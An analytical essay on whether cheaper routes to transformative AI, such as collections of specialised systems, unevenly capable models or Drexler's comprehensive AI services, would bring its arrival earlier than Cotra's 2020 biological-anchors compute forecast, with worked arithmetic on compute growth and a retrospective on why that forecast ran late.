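# Cheaper routes to transformative AI and their effect on timelines

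## What transformative AI means and how a cheaper route changes its date

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI, in one system or in many, whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Several well-known forecasts date its arrival to the year when somebody could afford to train a single, broadly capable AI model, based on an estimate of the computation required. These forecasts leave out other routes to the same effect: many specialised systems that together cover a lot of work, better use of existing models, teams of AI agents (systems that plan and act over many steps towards a goal), and systems that far outdo people at some tasks but do badly at others. If one of these routes turns out cheaper than the single model, TAI could arrive before the forecast date. How much earlier is partly a matter of calculation, but it also depends on what counts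 as transformative.

### A definition by effect

The term "transformative AI" originated at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a higher bar than it may sound. Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered the definition misread it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually means something far smaller. The organisation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed more after the original Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

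Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a compute-based forecast at Open Philanthropy in 2020, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that TAI would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from a little under 3% to about 32%. Over 25 years, the economy would double ten times instead of once, reaching about a thousand times its original size.

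This test doesn't depend on how the AI works, which Cotra said was deliberate. She and her colleagues wanted to describe the AI's impact without first settling whether it would come from one unified program or something more spread out, or whether the AI would have feelings. Filan worried that such an open definition makes it hard to know what is being forecast. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback, which is why she used a more concrete picture, a single trained model, to calculate a date.

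This openness separates TAI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive tasks people can do. AGI would very probably transform the world, but something well short of it might too. Karnofsky imagined systems that lack many human abilities but can read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise stress that AI could transform society without human-level cognition. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, gave other examples in 2024, including specialised AI that ends energy scarcity, a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and entrench itself, and a malicious actor who uses AI to make a virus that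 kills nearly everyone.

Not all of these would pass Cotra's test. An entrenched dictatorship might have a stagnant economy, and the virus would end growth. Convergence Analysis can include them because it defines TAI more loosely, as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Cheaper routes look more promising under this looser definition. The growth test is safer for estimating dates because it is harder to pass by accident.

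One weakness of defining TAI by economic growth is that growth shows up late. Open Philanthropy points out that by 1810 the Industrial Revolution may already have been all but certain to transform the world, though most of its effects still lay ahead. A compute-based forecast estimates when developers could build TAI, and the boom in growth would follow after a lag. The lag may also differ by route. Convergence Analysis notes that narrow systems would have to spread through ordinary adoption, whereas powerful AGI agents might not depend on it. A cheaper route could therefore be ready sooner but take longer to affect the economy.

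### Compute, and what it buys

AI developers pay for computation, or "compute", at two stages. Training makes a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. More compute at either stage can improve what AI does, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats growth in both as fundamental to progress. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a look back at Cotra's forecast.

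Raw FLOP counts don't account for improvements in algorithms, so forecasters use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) gives the example that developers in 2024 needed about a tenth of the physical compute they needed in 2022 to reach a given level of capability. A training run of the same physical size would therefore count for about ten times as much effective compute in 2024 as in 2022.

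Two more terms describe how broad and how even a system's abilities are. A narrow system is built and trained for a single kind of task. A chess engine, for example, beats every human player but cannot write a letter. An unbalanced system, often called "jagged", may cover many tasks, but it is superhuman at some and below human level at others. The language models of 2024 could draft a page of code faster than any programmer but, as Crox recalls, could fail to count the letter r in "strawberry". In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists the assumption that capabilities arrive together among common forecasting errors. Cotra made only part of that assumption. She assumed a single model, but one that could be superhuman at some things, have gaps elsewhere, and be somewhat less capable than a person overall.

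### Three ways to beat the forecast

A forecast of Cotra's type has two halves, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out as two questions: how much compute would it take to train TAI with the algorithms of 2020, and how likely is it that someone can afford that much in a given year? In simplified form, let R be the effective compute required and A the amount that the best-funded developer can afford today. If the affordable amount grows by a factor g every year, it reaches A × g^t after t years. The forecast date is the point where this rising curve meets the requirement:

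t = log(R/A) / log(g)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the requirement is a million times what anyone can afford now. With g = 3.6 the wait is about 10.8 years. With g = 10.7 it is about 5.8. (Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6 as the yearly growth that the older forecasts expected and 10.7 as the growth that came about.)

Cotra called this date a proxy and listed reasons why it could be too early or too late. A shortage of data or of suitable training environments could delay TAI even if the compute is available. Specialised models that are transformative in combination could bring it sooner.

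Under that last possibility, the same effect requires less compute, so R falls while everything else stays the same. Most arguments for the cheaper routes rest on this kind of reduction.

A forecast date can also move earlier because the forecaster lowers the bar and asks for a more modest effect. In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do almost all the tasks of a remote worker. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she thought it enough for AI to do most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, since AI that speeds up AI research would soon produce the rest. This also appears in the formula as a smaller R, but it is a different sort of gain. A system that meets the lower bar has not yet doubled the size of any economy, so the earlier date is a date for transformative AI only if the rest does follow soon. Otherwise the forecaster has made one of the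 errors on Ord's list, which is forecasting very different things while using the same words.

Finally, progress can speed up, which raises g. Cotra gives the example of a field that needs ten years of work to produce an AI scientist. If new tools make the whole field ten times faster, the wait shrinks to about one year, even though the amount of work left is the same.

### How many years a saving is worth

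The gain from needing less compute is easy to derive. Suppose a route achieves the same effect with k times less effective compute, so that the requirement is R/k. The wait becomes

[log(R/A) − log(k)] / log(g)

Subtract this from the original wait, and R and A both drop out:

years saved = log(k) / log(g)

This is the time ordinary growth would take to multiply effective compute by k. It does not depend on how far away TAI originally was, provided the saving is smaller than the gap.

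At g = 3.6, a tenfold saving brings the date of TAI forward by about 1.8 years and a thousandfold saving by about 5.4. At the faster pace of g = 10.7, the same savings bring it forward by only about 1.0 and 2.9 years, even though a tenfold saving would be a remarkable result.

A cheaper route saves less calendar time when growth is faster. If effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, a tenfold saving brings the date forward by less than a year. The saving as a share of the wait doesn't depend on the growth rate. With a millionfold gap, for example, a thousandfold saving halves the remaining time at any rate. Faster growth can also bring the date forward without a cheaper route. In the same example, raising the annual growth factor from 3.6 to 10.7 saves about five years, nearly as much as a thousandfold saving at the slower rate.

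The result depends heavily on g, and estimates of g differ. Crox puts recent growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year and the assumption in an influential 2023 model at about 2.5-fold. At those rates, a tenfold saving brings TAI forward by 0.9 or 2.5 years respectively. The relevant rate is the one between the earlier date and the original date, which may differ from today's. Crox expects physical compute to keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030, after which the next generation of data centres would cost companies hundreds of billions of dollars each. If effective compute only doubled each year, a tenfold saving would bring TAI forward by 3.3 years. If effective compute stopped growing before it met the original requirement, a cheaper route could determine whether TAI arrives at all.

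It is also easy to overstate k, which depends on the cost of everything the route needs. A thousand narrow systems at a thousandth of the price each save nothing. A hundred systems at a ten-thousandth each would give k = 100, which is worth 3.6 years at the slower growth rate and 1.9 at the faster. There is also a rough ceiling on k, because if developers could already afford a route many times over, somebody should have taken it by now. Cotra told Filan that she had trouble believing TAI could cost a million dollars without anyone having built it, though at $30 billion she was indifferent. Her reasoning applies less to routes that also require know-how or coordination among many parties, since money alone would not have made them possible.

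### Several routes at once

Even if no single route saves much time, having several could make an early date more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one route has a 20% chance of producing TAI by some year, a second has a 15% chance and a third has a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. If they overlap fully, so that the less likely routes succeed only if the most likely one does, the chance stays at 20%.

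Real cases probably lie in between. For example, there might be a 50% chance that an obstacle exists that would block all three routes. For their individual chances to remain 20%, 15% and 10%, the routes must have chances of 40%, 30% and 20% when the obstacle is absent. The overall chance that at least one route works is then about 33%.

Zershaaneh Qureshi's *Pathways to short TAI timelines* (Convergence Analysis, 2025) describes seven scenarios in which developers build TAI by 2035. Qureshi does not single out any of them as especially likely, but argues that having so many should make us more confident in an early date, because if progress stalls on one route, another may still succeed.

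Five of the seven scenarios differ in their answers to four questions: whether compute scaling continues for ten years or hits a serious bottleneck, whether wider feedback loops such as the reinvestment of AI profits restart it if it stalls, whether AI begins to improve AI within the decade, and how strongly it does so. In "Straight Path", continued scaling is enough. In "Rising Tide", scaling stalls and reinvestment restarts it. In "New Spark" and "New Engine", scaling stalls and AI-driven research takes over, with a moderate effect in "New Spark" and a strong one in "New Engine". "Dual Engine" has both continued scaling and AI-driven research. The other two scenarios fall outside this scheme. In "LLM Hybrid", developers combine language models with symbolic reasoning or new ways of learning, and in "Intelligent Network", many narrow systems are transformative together.

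The five scenarios are branches of a single decision tree, so they are mutually exclusive and their probabilities can be added. The number of scenarios is not evidence of anything, because it depends on how finely the tree is divided. Splitting "Rising Tide" by the cause of the stall, for example, would give eight scenarios with the same total probability. The scenarios also share conditions. Three of the five need AI-driven research to begin within the decade, and Qureshi accepts that such a period would probably peter out without investment and other background support. A collapse in funding would therefore make several scenarios less likely at once.

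A reader of Qureshi's summary asked whether seven "plausible" claims add up to a "likely" conclusion. Qureshi agreed that numbers would help, but said that small changes to the inputs of a first quantitative model had drastically changed its results.

I think a weaker version of the argument holds up.

If scaling stalls, the chance that another route succeeds depends on the cause of the stall. If developers run out of money or electricity for larger training runs, a network of narrow systems is little affected and may even attract effort that used to go elsewhere. If the work proves harder to automate than expected, every route becomes less likely to succeed. The seven scenarios therefore amount to perhaps three or four independent chances, and "Intelligent Network" is one of the few that do not depend on the size of the largest training run.

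## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and the routes it left out

Cotra's 2020 forecast put the median date for TAI near 2052. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model", a single model that would transform the world if people ran many copies of it, and when somebody could pay for that much. Cotra tied her estimates to biological quantities, such as the computing power of the brain, which gave the method its name. When she released the draft, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux". By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. If the forecast was too late because of the cheaper routes, that would be good evidence that they matter.

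### From a brain to a training run

Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, explains in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* that training costs more when the model is bigger and when its task is more complex. Cotra needed to estimate both model size and task complexity.

Cotra based the model's size on the human brain. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, fires about once a second, and her colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, which puts the brain at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra raised this tenfold for a transformative model. Such a model could be a little less capable than a person, which lowers the figure, but human designs tend to be much less efficient than natural ones, which raises it by more. She told Filan that eyes, for example, have many more "megapixels" than cameras and take far fewer resources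 to make. Her central figure was therefore 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

A model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, if it resembled the neural networks of 2020. Models with more parameters need more data, and Cotra assumed that the number of data points grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, so a model twice as large needs about 1.7 times as many.

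The last ingredient is the effective horizon length: how much subjective time must pass before anyone can tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once. One that learns to run research projects might have to work for months before the result is in. The total is then:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length in subjective seconds × number of data points

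Cotra applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model that runs at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, which puts it between a bee's brain and a mouse's. This gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price, and she was not surprised that nobody had spent that much.

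Cotra considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible for a transformative model, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She split the range into three parts and added three estimates of a different kind.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
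| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, about 32 seconds per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes; horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, about nine hours per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, about a year per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
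| None of these | The requirement is higher still | – | 10% |

The two extremes are products of time and computing speed. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, because models need far more experience than children do, and then gave less weight to amounts so low that some company would already have tried them. For evolution, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP per second, assuming that the typical ancestor was a tiny worm.

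The genome anchor, the oddest of the anchors, is based on the idea that evolution searched over short genomes that code for large brains, and that researchers might do the same. Cotra noted that, if this were right, the model that learns video games should have cost only about $2 million. Several groups had tried and failed to build something like it, so she gave the theory little weight.

### What developers could afford

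Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Such a run would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the medium-horizon estimate is 75 million times as large.

In Cotra's forecast, three trends would close the gap between the computation needed to train a transformative model and the amount a developer could afford. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country, a ceiling Cotra based on efforts like the Manhattan Project.

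Epoch AI summarizes the forecast as a chance of about 8% that a transformative model becomes affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median of 2052 to 2050, partly to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. Her estimates varied widely with the inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her chances of TAI by 2036 as 18% on her best guess, 2% on conservative assumptions and 45% on aggressive ones.

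### One model as a stand-in

Training one large model gave Cotra a specific project whose cost she could estimate, and it was close to how developers were already building the best AI systems. It is also an unusually brute-force approach, which is why Epoch AI describes the resulting date as a "soft upper bound". If developers can reach TAI by training one giant model in a certain year, they should reach it by that year at the latest. The bound is soft because the giant model might need something besides computation, or more computation than any of the anchors suggest.

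Using a single model as the stand-in for transformative AI affects the estimate substantially, because Cotra argued that such a model could transform the world on its own only if it could learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. It would have to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, or speed up research so much that human scientists could no longer keep up and contribute. Either way, it would keep encountering situations that were not in its training data. Models at the time learned far more slowly than people. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while a professional player needs a few.

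Cotra's proposed remedy was to train a model on the task of learning itself, which is why the forecast includes long horizons. It could take months of subjective time to tell which of two models learns better, just as it took whole generations in evolution. The long-horizon estimate is ten million times the short-horizon estimate, and much of that difference comes from requiring one model to manage without help.

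Cotra thought that models with short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do, including customer service, routine programming and fiddly factory jobs. Developers could train a separate model for each. Together with some hand-written software, these could form the kind of collection of specialised models that she thought might be a cheaper route to transformative AI than a single model. She gave Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services as an example. Still, automating 5% of work would fall far short of making the economy grow ten times faster, so this route needs either far more specialised models than she listed or a few in unusually important jobs.

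The other early possibility Cotra raised is an unbalanced system, whose strengths make up for its weaknesses. One precedent is the OpenAI bot that beat human players at Dota, a team combat game. Matches last about 20 minutes, but the bot trained with a horizon of only two minutes, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra thought something similar could happen in paid work. A model might evaluate new companies better than any venture capitalist but be unable to maintain professional relationships, which its human colleagues could handle. Dota has a single score, though, so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, whereas in an economy the missing skill may hold back everything else.

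Cotra weighed these possibilities against shortages of data and training environments that could delay TAI, and she assumed the two roughly cancelled out at the median. She expected obstacles to dominate in the near term, so her model's early probabilities were probably too high. Its later probabilities were probably too low, because she thought researchers would probably have found other paths by then. She told Filan that all of this together added less uncertainty than the compute requirement itself, which spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

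### Karnofsky's bound and Yudkowsky's objection

Karnofsky went further than Cotra on the cheaper routes. He wrote in Cold Takes that her method was for bounding the date of TAI rather than pinpointing it. He expected developers to reach TAI by combining narrower systems, without ever doing one master training run. On this reading, if the brain comparisons are informative, a forecast of 2052 is more a rough limit on how long the wait should be than a prediction that TAI will come that year.

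The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the method's best-known critic, also expected a different route to reach transformative AI first. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) he rejected the anchors themselves and argued that a change of approach would make the calculation irrelevant. He gave the example of aeroplanes, which went from impossible to build in 1900 to possible by 1920, a change that no measure of steadily improving efficiency would have captured. If the existing approach was going to take until the 2050s, he argued, many people would spend the intervening decades looking for a better one, and somebody would probably find it. He gave few dates, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* records that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

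Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was directed at assumptions about how TAI would be developed that Cotra had explicitly not made. That seems right, since an upper bound allows for TAI arriving earlier by another method. But Yudkowsky's point does make the bound less useful. If a faster method is expected, the bound gives little information about when TAI will arrive.

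Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that no new paradigm had appeared, but that Yudkowsky was still right to expect an earlier date, because he had reasoned that either deep learning would pay off quickly or something else would replace it. Deep learning does seem to be paying off quickly, so the episode provides little evidence about whether researchers find cheaper routes when the main one is slow.

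### Cotra's 2022 update

Two years after the draft, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave TAI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her earlier estimate for 2036 was 15%, slightly below the model's output. She called the new numbers volatile.

She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first two concern how much TAI requires. The first was the lower bar mentioned earlier, AI that automates most of machine-learning research and engineering. A model that handles one field should be smaller than a model that handles them all. The second was that this field may not need efficient learners or long horizons. Models can train on an enormous amount of code from public repositories, companies' private ones, and slightly weaker models. Most of the thinking behind a program is also visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much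 of the thought and experimentation behind it. And much of AI research consists of small changes to a model's design or training method, which a tireless programmer can try one after another without any deep ability to learn.

She had not seen evidence that efficient learning had become cheap to train. She argued that it could come later, after models that learn inefficiently had greatly sped up AI research. This fully qualifies as a cheaper route, since an uneven system does the work it is suited to and the remaining capabilities come later. Its weakness is that small changes may yield only the easy improvements, and research would then slow down before it produces an AI scientist.

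Cotra also gave more weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough, with a horizon of only one second. She corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low, and she expected commercial success to draw in more investment than her trend lines allowed for. Other developments were reasons to expect longer timelines: new results on language models suggested that data must grow in full proportion to the number of parameters, and companies had been slower than she expected to turn these models into products. Even after these changes, she gave only about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost under $10 billion.

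### How much did faster growth explain?

The 2026 retrospective gives a different cause, which is that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Cotra had forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve about 1.3-fold a year and it improved about threefold. On a logarithmic scale, that mistake accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth. The rest comes from smaller errors in the same direction, such as leaving out changes in the length of training runs.

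The gap may be wider than these figures show. Cotra's doubling times for the years after 2025 combine to give growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, even before any of her ceilings apply.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest needed 44 times less computation to match the oldest, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a simple image test but not for a transformative task that nobody has yet achieved. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Later work found that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and faster at the frontier.

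To see how much the error mattered, suppose that developers in 2020 could use 10^23 FLOP in a training run, as GPT-3's did, and that effective compute then grows at a constant rate. The table gives the year, rounded to the nearest whole year, in which effective compute reaches each of Cotra's central estimates.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
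| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's medium-horizon estimate, which sits near the middle of her distribution, comes within reach in 2031 at the faster growth rate. That date still assumes training one giant model with the original amount of compute, rather than finding a route that needs less. At 3.6-fold growth, the date is 2041. Cotra's own median was later still because she expected growth to slow as spending, hardware and algorithms approached their limits.

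Crox reached almost the same date by another method. He put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030. This tests the single-model forecast less cleanly, since Davidson's addition had already moved Cotra's date ten years earlier. But the agreement between the two calculations suggests that the growth rates account for most of the result in both.

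Similar corrections were possible much earlier. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn kept Cotra's framework but changed the inputs, and got a median of 2036 for when the necessary computation becomes available. He had two more years of data and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster. He also argued that Cotra's model was too confident because she had entered quantities like the rate of algorithmic improvement as single values instead of ranges. According to Astral Codex Ten, her model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the present median.

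TAI has not arrived, so the "error" in the 2020 forecast is its distance from current forecasts, which could also be wrong. But the evidence does establish that one of Cotra's inputs was wrong by a lot, and that correcting it is enough to produce a date around 2030.

The cheaper routes therefore explain little of the past error, but they could still move the date. If short horizons are enough, as Cotra came to think more likely, the date in the table moves from 2031 to 2028. At the slower growth rate, the same change would bring the date forward by about six years. Her argument about timing now also counts against the cheaper routes. She expected researchers to find other paths if they had decades to look, and faster growth leaves them much less time, although far more people and money are now devoted to the search.

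Astral Codex Ten considers the short-horizon anchor already refuted, because models can do most tasks that take a person seconds, and many that take hours, without having transformed the world. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's horizon is how long each training example has to be, while the one tracked by the evaluation group METR is how long a task the finished model can complete. A model might train mostly on short examples and still manage long tasks, as Cotra thought possible. Developers also haven't yet reached the anchor's central estimate of 10^31 FLOP. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute in 2026 would be around 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, about a seventieth of that amount. The evidence against the lifetime anchor is stronger, since by the same arithmetic developers passed its central estimate around 2025.

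### What "algorithmic progress" already includes

Measured algorithmic progress can include gains from the cheaper routes, which complicates treating the two as rival explanations. Researchers measure it by choosing a level of performance and calculating how much less computation a newer method needs to reach it. They count the reduction whether it comes from a better architecture, cleaner data, or a small specialised model that matches a large general one on the chosen test. The image models in the study that Cotra relied on were themselves narrow systems that could only label pictures.

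Cotra proposed methods for shortening horizons. For example, developers can have people rate a model's individual steps, so that training need not wait months for a result. They can also break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning, let the model work through them, and then train it to produce the conclusion directly. Cotra expected developers to need years to learn how to use such methods, and thought it more plausible that they would bring horizons down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She added that a more accurate forecasting model would shift weight towards the short-horizon anchor over time, but she did not build this into hers.

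If the measured threefold annual improvement already reflects some of these methods, a forecaster who uses that rate and also moves to the short-horizon anchor counts part of the saving twice. The 2028 date in the table is therefore probably a little early, even if short horizons are enough.

The measure mostly misses other routes. Letting a finished model reason for longer increases the compute needed to run it, but not to train it. Astral Codex Ten attributes a visible jump in model abilities around 2024 to this technique, and notes that it involved a quantity Cotra was not tracking, though probably one too small to explain much of her error. Comparing one model with its successor also misses any gains from different systems dividing up the work. Nor can an efficiency figure be used to determine whether a system with uneven abilities would be enough, because that depends on which abilities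 turn out to be needed.

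## Drexler's proposal: many AI services instead of one general system

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed the collection of specialised models that Cotra mentioned as a possible cheaper route. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could come to do everything people can do without anyone building a single system that does it all.

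Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom also worked. Bostrom's 2014 book had popularized the scenario of an AI agent that repeatedly improves itself until it far outperforms people at everything. Drexler called his alternative comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Most of the report is about safety, but Drexler also claims that highly capable services covering a wide range of tasks would come before any such agent.

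### Services and the space of tasks

Drexler started from how AI already worked, with research and development producing systems that performed tasks somebody wanted done. He uses "AI service" to mean a system that delivers a limited result for some task, using limited time and resources. His favourite example is a translation system, which takes in text, puts out text in another language, and stops. Extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology would improve its translations, so a service with a narrow task can still have very broad knowledge. A service can also be an agent, such as a self-driving car that plans and acts only to complete a trip.

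Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A request goes to the nearest suitable tile. If no tile covers the request, a service that is slower and uses more resources builds a new tile, perhaps by adapting a neighbouring one. If that fails too, the request goes to a still broader service that can carry out AI research.

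Finding the right service for a task looked feasible in 2019. Deep-learning systems already represented images, sentences and products as lists of numbers, with similar things having similar numbers. One search method could pick the 100 nearest matches out of more than ten million in milliseconds, and Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. But recommending a product is much easier than deciding which combination of services could run a clinical trial.

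Building a new service is itself a task, so a service can do it. The collection is general because it can add services for whatever people ask for next, even if no single service can do everything. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that the C in CAIS, which stands for "comprehensive", serves the same purpose as the G in AGI. He avoided "general" because people who hear "AGI" tend to imagine an agent.

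### Learning and competence

People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. Drexler thought that definitions of superintelligence had conflated these two abilities. They usually go together in people, but an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems.

AI developers routinely separate learning a task from performing it. They train a system, freeze its parameters, and release copies that perform the task without learning anything further. AI systems can also pool experience in a way that people can't. A developer of self-driving cars can collect data from millions of miles of driving a day, train one improved version, and install it in every car.

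Cotra's estimates include long, expensive training horizons because her single model has to be an efficient learner. In Drexler's scheme, the released system only has to be competent because the learning takes place during development. Developers can spread the cost of that learning over every copy they release.

This moves the need for efficient learning to the process that develops the services. If a job keeps presenting new situations, someone has to keep producing new versions of the service, and a development process that needs a million examples can't handle a situation that has come up only twice. Drexler expected methods for learning from a few examples to keep improving. Until they do, services should be cheapest for highly repetitive work, and research is not an obvious example of such work.

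### Why Drexler called it the short path

In the talk, Drexler described services as "the short path" to superintelligence. His argument starts from the assumption that AI will eventually be able to do any human task, which includes the tasks that make up AI research.

Drexler then argues that these tasks are fairly narrow and only loosely connected. Researchers devise training algorithms, write benchmarks, search for better network designs and lay out chips, and none of this requires a system that can do everything. Developers can therefore automate the tasks piecemeal, starting with the easiest.

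By 2018, programs had begun to automate parts of AI development. Some designed neural networks that outperformed those designed by people, and others discovered better rules for adjusting a network during training. A senior person at DeepMind told Drexler that another laborious task, choosing hyperparameters (the settings researchers fix before training starts), would always need human judgment. A DeepMind paper then showed a program doing it better than people.

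People still had to decide what these programs should search through, and Drexler expected research to depend on human insight for some time. But automation can speed up research long before it is complete, because researchers can test their ideas faster and combine them more easily with what already works. Each improvement adds to the methods that everyone uses, which makes the next one easier. Over time, people contribute fewer, higher-level ideas. Drexler calls this recursive improvement, but the technology improves as a whole, without any system having to rewrite itself.

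Drexler gave two reasons why a self-improving agent would not reach transformative capabilities before AI services did. Such an agent would have to be good at AI development before it could become good at anything more dramatic, and its developers could use that skill directly in ordinary research. It would also be harder to build, because developers would have to put all the necessary skills into one autonomous system, and drawing a boundary around a system, Drexler wrote, "does not simplify its contents".

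Drexler's argument is fairly convincing against agents that rewrite themselves, but Cotra's forecast was not about those. Her transformative model is also a product of ordinary research, with weights that developers can freeze after training. His argument does not show that a full range of services would arrive before that model. Automated research might even produce the large general model first.

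### What a petaFLOP can do

Drexler also estimated in his report that a machine running at one petaFLOP per second (10^15 FLOP per second) probably matches or exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. Such a machine cost about $150,000 in 2017.

He reached this figure by comparing AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work. For each task, he calculated what share of a petaFLOP machine the AI system needs to work at human speed, and guessed what share of the brain's activity the same task would take up. Then:

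ratio = share of the brain ÷ share of the machine

A ratio of 100 means that the machine has 100 times the brain's capacity, judged by that task.

| Task | Computing needed (FLOP per second) | Share of the machine | Assumed share of the brain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images, ten per second | 10^10 | 1/100,000 | 1/1,000 | 100 |
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 |
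| Translating one sentence per second | 10^11 | 1/10,000 | 1/100 | 100 |

An older comparison of robot vision with the retina, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, gives a ratio of about 10. Overall, Drexler concluded that the ratio is probably about 10 or more.

If that is right, running human-level AI would be very cheap once somebody had the software. A $150,000 machine used continuously for four years costs about $4.30 an hour before electricity. If it does the work of ten brains, that is about 43 cents an hour per brain.

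Drexler estimated that the same machine could also train the image and speech systems in hours and the translation system in weeks. Broader models later needed far more computation. Training GPT-3, which came out the year after the report, would have taken a petaFLOP machine about ten years. Drexler's answer to high training costs was that developers train a system once and can then run any number of copies.

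The weak point is the assumed share of the brain, which is a matter of judgment. Assuming that the image system matches only a hundred-thousandth of the brain's activity gives a ratio of 1, though Drexler considered anything below a thousandth hard to defend for this kind of visual processing. Estimates based on copying the brain's mechanisms are much higher. Those of Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, for example, range from 1 to 10 million petaFLOP per second, depending on how much detail the copy needs.

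A more basic limitation is that Drexler's comparison covers perception and translation but not management or scientific research. He also deliberately left out the formation of long-term memories. By 2023 he thought language models had strengthened his case by extending the comparison to tasks that more obviously involve thinking.

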